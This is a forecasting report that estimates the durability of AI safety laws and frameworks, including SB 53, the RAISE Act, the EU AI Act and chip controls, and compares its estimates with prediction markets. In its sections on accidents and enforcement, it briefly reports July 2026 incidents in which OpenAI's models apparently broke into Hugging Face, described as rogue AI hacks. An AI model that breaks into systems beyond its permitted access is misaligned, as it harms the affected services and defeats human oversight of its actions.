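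Sunk costs would matter more for stricter duties, such as securing model weights against theft. Suppose a duty costs a company $100 million to set up and $10 million a year to run. Over ten years, repeal saves the company $200 million if it comes before the company complies, but only $100 million afterwards. A company that has already paid may also want newer rivals to face the same costs. OpenAI's request to extend SB 53 is consistent with this, since it was already adopting the monitoring it wanted the law to require. Postponing a rule prolongs the period before companies have paid to comply, when they gain most from repeal. This may partly explain why most of the weakening of AI laws has come before their duties applied.

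### Accidents

The US drug law of 1962 is probably the best-known case of an accident strengthening a rule. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and by mid-1962 his bill to regulate it was in trouble. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States had largely escaped the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Congress passed the bill that autumn without a dissenting vote.

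The 1962 US drug amendments required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and ended automatic approval when the FDA missed a deadline. Both changes remain in force 64 years later. The thalidomide disaster won the amendments enough votes to pass, but most of their content came from an existing bill. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had blocked thalidomide under the old law, which gave the agency no power to demand proof that a drug worked.

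After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, regulators paused the licensing of new reactors for about a year. They then required better control rooms, operator training and evacuation plans. The industry also set up its own inspection body. Here too the accident strengthened an existing movement, since at least seven of the 16 state moratoria on new plants were already law.

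These cases are famous because the rules became stricter, and nobody has counted the accidents that changed nothing. Both cases had a clear cause, an agency with the power to act, and pending proposals. The AI incidents of July 2026 only partly met those conditions. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Governor Newsom ordered new safety recommendations, but California's legislature did not change SB 53. The incidents killed nobody, and a deadly one would probably have a larger effect, though that is a guess based on other industries.

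### Thresholds that fall behind

A rule tied to a technical threshold can stop working even if its text doesn't change. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Between 1993 and January 2002, presidents revised that limit seven times and raised it nearly a thousandfold (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002), which means it more than doubled each year on average.

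These updates caused problems too. The government justified the last increase by predicting that ten manufacturers would soon be selling computers that fast, but GAO found only one that was. A letter from an industry coalition had prompted the increase. Officials also considered the measure of speed outdated, and by 2006 the government had replaced it, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The State Department argued that the controls no longer worked because buyers could link weaker machines together, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked machines were not as capable.

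AI thresholds are similarly disputed. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while SB 53 starts at 10^26. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main thresholds, including the EU's, ignore inference, the computing used when a model runs. Developers can improve results by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough inference, putting the model well below both thresholds.

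Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new techniques for the later stages of training let developers cut compute in the initial stage roughly tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next major model to use more compute again, so compute thresholds may still cover the leading models even if they miss efficient rivals.

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030. A rule written for a few frontier developers would then apply to much of the industry, and more companies would want it changed. SB 53's revenue threshold limits this problem.

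*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent safety audits, notes that both inference and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, have grown in importance, and it therefore recommends that any threshold in law be changeable. Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the European Commission can itself amend the EU's threshold. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave California's attorney general a similar power, but the final law leaves changes to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The European method makes it easier to keep the rule current, but it would also make it easier for a hostile Commission to raise the threshold until the rule covered hardly any models.

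Another option is to avoid technical thresholds. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that reporting duties and whistleblower protections can survive a change in how developers build AI, but he doubts that they are enough to deal with the largest risks. If he is right, the least demanding AI rules are the most likely to last.

### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Suppose a legislature has a 10% chance of passing any bill on a subject in a given year. A permanent law then has at most a 10% chance of repeal that year, while a law due to expire that year has at least a 90% chance of ending. In practice, legislatures renew expiring laws more often than this because the deadline forces them to pay attention, but supporters still have to win another vote.

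Patashnik recommends short terms for programmes that will quickly gain a strong constituency, such as dental benefits for older people. Where beneficiaries are scattered or have little political influence, he would make the programme as permanent as possible, or at least have it last a decade. By that reasoning, an AI safety law is a poor candidate for an expiry date. An expiry date can help a rule, however, if it applies to an exemption. The 60-day period for fixing breaches in Colorado's 2026 law ends in 2030, so the law will become stricter unless legislators act.

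SB 53 and the AI Act rely on review clauses, which require officials to reconsider a law but leave it in force. California's first annual recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis. *Article 112* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the Act more broadly by August 2028. LawAI, a legal research group, recommends pairing periodic reviews with a body capable of carrying out the updates. Reviews can keep a law from becoming outdated, but they also give opponents a regular occasion to ask for cuts. Cuts can also happen without a scheduled evaluation, since the EU amended the Act two years before the 2028 deadline.

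### Choosing a reference class for AI

Forecasters have to decide which past rules an AI rule most resembles. SB 53 could be compared with other statutes, with other limits on a particular technology, or with the few other recent AI laws. Rules in groups like these have ended outright at very different rates, so the forecast depends heavily on which group is used.

| Reference class | Yearly hazard | Share left after five years |
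|---|---|---|
| Federal programmes in their first decade | 1% | 95% |
| Bans on police use of facial recognition | 6% | 73% |
| Six prominent AI laws since 2024 | 13% | 50% |

The largest class gives the most reliable rate but bears the least resemblance to SB 53, while the 13% rests on a single repeal.

High public attention is the best-supported reason to expect AI rules to be less durable than average. In Freitas-Groff's referendum data, heavily covered policies persisted somewhat less often. There is also good evidence that rapid technical change leads to rules being revised, as happened with computer export rules and the AI companies' own frameworks, but it is much less clear that it leads to repeal.

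The argument that rivalry between states weakens rules rests on individual cases. US software companies complained about foreign competitors while the government was loosening its encryption controls, and Trump cited China when he cancelled the signing of the May 2026 testing order. Chinese developers have become stronger rivals despite limited access to chips. Moonshot's president said the shortage "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune reported in July 2026. Competition from China gives American companies an argument against domestic rules, but it is also the main reason for controls on chip exports.

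The claim that very large investments will make AI rules fragile is mostly conjecture. Epoch AI's median projection is that the hardware for the largest training run will cost about $200 billion by 2030. Investors spending that much can afford to lobby heavily, but they can also easily afford to comply with a law like SB 53. No study here compares how long rules last in industries with different levels of investment.

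AI rules have public support, but it may protect them less than it seems. Patashnik thinks polls taken when a law passes are a poor guide to whether it will last, and gives more weight to organised groups. The net neutrality rules were popular and were still reversed. Visible incidents have strengthened rules in other industries, but the evidence for this consists of famous examples.

Companies' preference for a single standard could protect a federal law once Congress passes one, but it threatens state laws. Leading the Future says it supports candidates who favour a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. It is untested whether companies would defend a national standard that imposes real duties on them.

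How far to adjust a rate for these features depends on which cases it came from. The six AI laws already faced intense attention, heavy lobbying and fast technical change, so raising their 13% rate for the same reasons would count them twice. The 1% rate comes mostly from programmes that few people had heard of, so it needs raising for a contested AI law.

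## How likely are current AI safety rules to survive?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each have roughly a 75% chance of still being in force at the end of 2028, and a little under a 60% chance at the end of 2031. Each has only about a one in six chance of reaching the end of 2031 without a material change. The EU's duties on general-purpose models are less likely to be repealed. AI companies will probably keep their safety frameworks but will almost certainly rewrite them. All figures in this section without a named source are this report's own estimates.

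The method is to choose a starting hazard rate for each kind of rule, update it with the short record of AI rules, and then adjust for politics. Whether a rule will be in force, whether it will be unchanged, and whether it will be enforced are separate questions, so each needs its own estimate.

### Choosing a starting rate

No study has measured how long state technology laws last, and Gravey and Jordan's work on EU law gives no usable rate. The closest large sample is Berry, Burden and Howell's set of US federal programmes. In each year of their first decade, these programmes had a 1% chance of being terminated and about a 4.5% chance of being either terminated or restructured. Those are the starting rates for all the AI statutes, American and European. The referendum policies Freitas-Groff studied lasted longer, but voters approved them directly, and most of the data covers policies that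 were already old.

For executive orders, the relevant reversal rate is the one after the presidency changes party. *Between Two Fires* reports that new presidents revoked 3% to 7% of their predecessor's orders in the first year after the handovers of 2001, 2009 and 2017. In 2025 the share was 64%.

Company frameworks most resemble the online privacy schemes that Gellman and Dixon reviewed, which closed or went dormant at a rate of 23% a year.

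### Adding the AI record

A starting rate can be written as a number of events over a number of law-years, and the AI record can then be added to both:

updated hazard = (starting events + AI events) / (starting law-years + AI law-years)

This is the usual Bayesian method for a hazard that stays constant over time. As an invented example, suppose AI laws had failed three times in 15 law-years. If the forecaster gives the 4.5% starting rate the same weight as 100 law-years of data, it counts as 4.5 events, and the updated hazard is (4.5 + 3) / (100 + 15) = 6.5%. If the forecaster gives it the weight of only 20 law-years, it counts as 0.9 events, and the updated hazard is (0.9 + 3) / (20 + 15) = 11%.

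The weight of 20 or 100 law-years reflects a judgement about how relevant the original data are to AI laws. Berry, Burden and Howell observed thousands of programme-years. If all of them counted in full, what happens to AI laws over the next decade would barely change the forecast. But the survival of a small grant programme is limited evidence about the survival of a law that OpenAI and the Justice Department both care about, so the starting rate deserves much less weight than its sample size suggests.

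Of the six prominent AI laws, one was repealed in 7.6 law-years, and three were repealed, diluted or delayed in 5.8 law-years. Duties that had already taken effect were softened once in about six years.

| Type of failure | Starting rate | Updated, if worth 20 law-years | If worth 50 | If worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | 1% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Repeal, dilution or delay | 4.5% | 15% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
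| Weakening of duties already in effect | 4.5% | 7.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

The estimates below use the middle weight of 50, which more than doubles the first two starting rates. That increase already reflects the pressures particular to AI laws, so the estimates include no further adjustment for them.

A weight of 50 also means that a few years without a weakening barely change the estimate. Two more such law-years would lower it only from 5.8% to 5.6%, while one weakening in that time would raise it to 7.3%.

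Counting Colorado's replacement of its first law as a repeal probably makes the repeal rate slightly too high. Under a stricter definition, the record would contain no repeals, and the updated rate would be 0.5 / 57.6, or 0.9%.

### The midterms, the veto and the 2028 election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changing hands. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the morning after the election, said Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

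On those provisional numbers, a Democratic bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes that the veto applies to any federal AI law. President Trump keeps that power until his term ends on 20 January 2029.

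Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, argues that the election result upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. This is true of a ban on state laws without a federal standard to replace them, which Democrats can now block. It is less clear that state laws are more secure overall, because a federal safety standard has become more likely, and Trump and the AI companies would probably want it to replace state rules. Such a deal is a bigger threat to SB 53 than repeal by California's legislature.

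Hashim predicts that Congress will pass such a law in the first few months of 2027. He expects it to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption, and thinks that Trump, stung by the defeat, might sign it. In a column summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton counters that there was also strong pressure to regulate social media after 2016, but Congress never passed anything meaningful, which left the matter mostly to judges and juries.

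Newton's precedent seems the better guide to how quickly Congress will act. Hashim himself says that AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, so members of Congress may not feel they must act quickly. But the social media companies of 2017 were not asking for a national standard, and several AI companies now are. A fair estimate is a 40% chance that a federal law on frontier AI is in force by the end of 2028, and 60% by the end of 2031. If one passes, it has perhaps an even chance of displacing the main duties in the state frontier laws, which makes the risk of displacement 20% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2031.

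The president elected in 2028 takes office three weeks after the end of that year, so the estimates for the end of 2028 don't cover a change of president, while those for the end of 2031 cover nearly three years under the new one. If one party wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress, it could pass a preemption law, or a much stricter safety law, without the other party's consent once it has 60 senators or finds a way around the filibuster. Ragusa and Birkhead found that united majorities new to power are the most likely to repeal major laws, so a federal AI law that one party passes alone in 2027 would be at risk from 2029.

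Federal attempts to preempt state AI laws can also discourage states from passing them, even if the attempts fail. In the first half of 2026, 29 states enacted AI laws, and Tech Policy Press (2026) suggests that federal pressure may have kept the number down. Survival rates omit laws that legislatures never pass because they expect Congress to override them.

### In force, unchanged and enforced

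"Survive" can mean at least three things, so the table of estimates has separate columns for them:

- **In force** means that the rule's main duties legally apply on the date in question. A rule that its makers replace still counts if the replacement keeps most of those duties. A state law that federal law has displaced does not.
- **Materially unchanged** means in force, and that nobody has added, removed, narrowed or postponed a main duty since 5 December 2026. Strengthening counts as a change.
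- **Enforced** means in force, and that officials have publicly used the rule against at least one company in the previous two years, through a fine, a lawsuit or a binding order. For voluntary measures, it means that there is public evidence of people carrying them out.

Multiplying the three figures would not give the chance that a rule is in force, unchanged and enforced, partly because it would count the risk of repeal more than once. The second and third figures already include that risk, since a repealed law is neither unchanged nor enforced.

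Enforcing a rule may also make it more likely to change, because enforcement gives companies a reason to lobby for cuts. A rule that nobody enforces may stay unchanged for decades. Suppose a law has an 80% chance of being in force, a 50% chance of being unchanged and a 40% chance of being enforced. Multiplying these gives a 16% chance of all three, but the true chance could be anywhere from 10%, if enforcement usually leads to amendment, to 40%, if officials enforce the law only when it is unchanged.

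### Estimates for the end of 2028 and of 2031

For example, SB 53 will stay in force only if it is not repealed, overridden by federal law, or struck down in court. Its chance of survival is the product of its chances of avoiding each of these threats, given that the others have not ended the law.

| Danger | Chance of avoiding it by end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal, at 2.6% a year | 95% | 87% |
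| Displacement by federal law | 80% | 70% |
| A court striking down the main duties | 97% | 95% |
| **All three** | **74%** | **58%** |

The court figures are guesses. The Justice Department's litigation team has not yet won a ruling against a frontier AI law, and companies that already publish safety frameworks have little reason to sue.

The chance that SB 53 stays unchanged is much lower, largely because California may strengthen it. Ziosi and colleagues write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. In early December the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to tighten the state's rules and slow the development of AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. A reasonable guess is that there is a 45% chance that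 California materially strengthens SB 53 by the end of 2028, and a 65% chance by 2031.

With the 5.8% yearly hazard for duties already in effect, SB 53 has a 65% chance of being in force and no weaker at the end of 2028, and a 43% chance at the end of 2031. The chance that it is materially unchanged, neither weakened nor strengthened, is 36% at the end of 2028 and 15% at the end of 2031. The first two figures are the relevant ones for judging whether protection will remain, and the last two for planning a company's compliance budget.

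The other estimates in the table use the same reasoning with different inputs. The table's ranges come from varying the political assumptions and the weight given to the starting rate, and are not statistical 95% ranges.

| Rule | In force, 2028 | In force, 2031 | Unchanged, 2028 | Unchanged, 2031 | Enforced, 2028 | Enforced, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 60–85% | 40–70% | 25–45% | 10–25% | 25–55% | 20–50% |
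| New York RAISE Act | 60–85% | 40–70% | 25–50% | 10–25% | 20–45% | 20–50% |
| Illinois SB 315 | 55–85% | 35–70% | 25–50% | 10–25% | 15–40% | 15–45% |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 75–90% | 50–80% | 45–70% | 15–40% | 10–25% | 10–35% |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 90–98% | 80–95% | 60–80% | 30–55% | 30–60% | 50–75% |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | 65–85% | 75–90% | 40–60% | 20–40% | 5–20% | 40–65% |
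| Federal testing order of June 2026 | 80–95% | 50–85% | 45–70% | 15–35% | 60–80% | 40–70% |
| US limits on chip sales to China | 90–97% | 75–92% | 10–25% | Under 5% | 80–95% | 65–90% |
| One AI company's safety framework | 85–97% | 70–90% | 5–15% | Under 3% | 65–90% | 50–80% |

The three state frontier laws will tend to survive or fall together, because one act of Congress could displace them all. If their fates were independent, the chance that all three are in force at the end of 2028 would be about 40%. With a shared 20% risk that Congress displaces them, it is about 62%. Illinois's law is slightly less likely to survive than the others because its compulsory audits are the most demanding duty in any of the three laws, and the one companies have most reason to oppose.

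Enforcement is harder to predict than repeal. New York State opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have to register by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Registration gives the state a list of the companies its law covers, which New York City never had for its law on hiring tools. State officials should also find breaches more easily than the city, because they have few companies to watch, while the city has thousands of employers to check.

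California's attorney general has shown that he is willing to take a frontier developer to court. On 15 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit reveals more about his willingness to sue than about SB 53, because that law's disclosure rules did not cover the July break-in. An attorney general could therefore spend years on AI cases without ever using SB 53. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks that settling for the narrower law was a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

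Congress is less likely to override Colorado's 2026 law than the frontier laws, because the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI. The law also passed with large majorities in both chambers, after industry had won most of what it wanted. Its weak point is enforcement, because the attorney general has little money for it. A public case should become more likely after 2030, when companies will no longer get 60 days to fix a breach.

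No higher legislature can preempt the EU's AI Act, and the Digital Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged while loosening much else. Repealing those duties would require a proposal from the Commission, whose AI Office enforces them. Amendment is more likely, especially around the evaluation due by August 2028.

The high-risk duties are the only rules in the table that become more likely to be in force over time. They start in December 2027 and August 2028, and a second postponement could easily leave some of the main ones pending at the end of 2028. A delayed version would probably start within the following three years. Because the duties start so late, fines under them are unlikely by 2028.

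**Federal executive measures.** President Trump signed the testing order himself, so the main risk before January 2029 is that he changes his mind. A 5% annual risk of revocation seems enough to cover that. The risk after that depends on whether 2025 was exceptional. If the presidency changes party, the chance of revocation in the first year is about 5% if the new president behaves as those before 2025 did, and 64% if he or she behaves as Trump did that year. If we average those two figures and assume an even chance that the presidency changes party, the risk at the handover is about 20%. Including the risk before then, the order has about a 72% chance of surviving the handover.

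That may be slightly pessimistic, since a Democratic president would probably want more testing than the order provides and might replace the order with something stricter. Until the framework is published, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the testing stays the same.

The chip controls are much more likely to be changed than removed. Some limits on sales to China have been in place since 2022, and both parties support them in principle, so their complete removal is unlikely. But the government changed its policy on which chips China may buy about three times between April 2025 and January 2026. If material changes averaged one a year, the chance of none in the next two years would be about 13%.

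**Company frameworks.** The privacy schemes had 5 closures in 22 scheme-years. Adding about nine years of AI frameworks, with no withdrawals, gives 5 / 31, or 16% a year. That rate is too high for AI companies now, because California already requires large developers to publish a framework, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. A company that withdrew its framework would be breaking the law, so 4% a year is a more sensible estimate. The estimate would need to rise if Congress overrode the state laws without imposing a similar requirement.

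Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have materially revised the contents of their safety frameworks on about ten dates over a combined nine years, and loosened a commitment on five of those dates. If revisions came at random at the same pace, a framework would have about a 10% chance of going two years without a material revision, and about a 30% chance of going two years without being loosened. The chance of going five years without being loosened would be 6%.

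### How much the assumptions matter

Forecasts of formal repeal depend little on the starting rate. If the true hazard is 3% a year rather than 1%, five-year survival falls from 95% to 86%, and most laws would still probably last. The starting rate matters more for forecasts that a law will survive unchanged, because tripling a hazard of 4.5% a year lowers the five-year share from 79% to 48%, making change about as likely as not. Anyone relying on the exact terms of an AI rule should therefore be much less confident than someone who only needs the rule to exist.

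The weight of the starting rate matters less than the updating table might suggest. For SB 53, increasing that weight from 20 to 100 law-years raises the estimated chance of avoiding repeal through the end of 2028 from 91% to 96%.

Congress matters far more. If there is a 25% chance of a federal frontier law by then, and a 40% chance that such a law would displace SB 53, then SB 53 has an 83% chance of being in force. If those chances are 55% and 65%, SB 53's chance falls to 59%. Nearly all of the uncertainty about the state frontier laws is about whether a single federal bill will pass and displace them, and historical repeal rates are little help in predicting that.

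The table would count SB 53 as a failure even if Congress displaced it with the stricter bill that Hashim describes.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts are mostly about Congress. There appear to be none on whether the states will repeal their laws or whether the EU will postpone the high-risk duties again, although those forecasts would be the most useful to the companies affected.

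On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38% in November 2025. By March 2026, after Congress had left preemption out of the annual defence bill, it was down to 24%, with only 13 traders. The question would also resolve as yes if a law overrode just one kind of state AI regulation, or only penalised states for having such rules, so even a correct forecast of 24% would have implied a smaller risk for SB 53.

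Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* is a closer match for the table. It stood at 50%, compared with the estimate of 20% here, but it deserves almost no weight because it had only one trader. That trader bet on the basis of a wrong deadline, which an AI tool had written into the question's description, and sold when the question's creator pointed out the error. The 50% is probably just the market's opening price.

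Bettors on Polymarket put the chance that the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027 at 28% in mid-May 2026 (*U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*) and 13% on 30 May (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*). To count, a bill had to contain at least one of several strong provisions, such as a ban on releasing certain AI systems or limits on how developers train them. White House plans for the testing order collapsed between those dates, which might explain the fall. But total trading rose by only about $1,000 in that time, so one or two people could have moved the odds.

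All of these prices date from before the midterms. Of the forecasts made since, Hashim's is the most optimistic about federal law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith are more cautious. They expect the patchwork of state laws to continue and think a federal standard is possible, which is close to this report's view. They also report a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the vote. We can't tell from share prices whether investors were worried about safety rules or about the limits on data centres that voters approved the same day in at least 38 places, by Newsroom America's count.

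### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few forecasts of this kind have reached their deadline. One that has is Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, which covered the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. It had 61 traders and resolved no. One trader had argued that the others underrated the Senate's budget rules, but the ban failed mainly because the deal between Senators Cruz and Blackburn fell apart. The trader predicted the outcome correctly but was mostly wrong about why, which is a reason not to read too much into a single correct forecast.

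The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order within two months, but it directed the Justice Department to sue states instead of banning their laws. The report's own assessment, *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, called the prediction only partially resolved because no case had reached the Supreme Court. It seems easier to predict that a politician will attack a rule than when a court or legislature will overturn it.

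Ragusa's forecasts for the Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act have a different weakness. Both were sound about repeal as he defined it, but they gave people who depended on those laws little idea of what to expect.

The preemption market can be scored once the January 2027 deadline passes. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. If Congress has passed nothing by the deadline, the 38% forecast will score 0.14 (0.38²) and the 24% forecast 0.06. Both are good scores, but one question cannot show whether a forecaster is reliable, since an event with a true chance of 38% fails to happen most of the time. The 54 estimates in the table here are a weaker test than 54 independent ones would be, because so many of them depend on the same federal bill and the same election.
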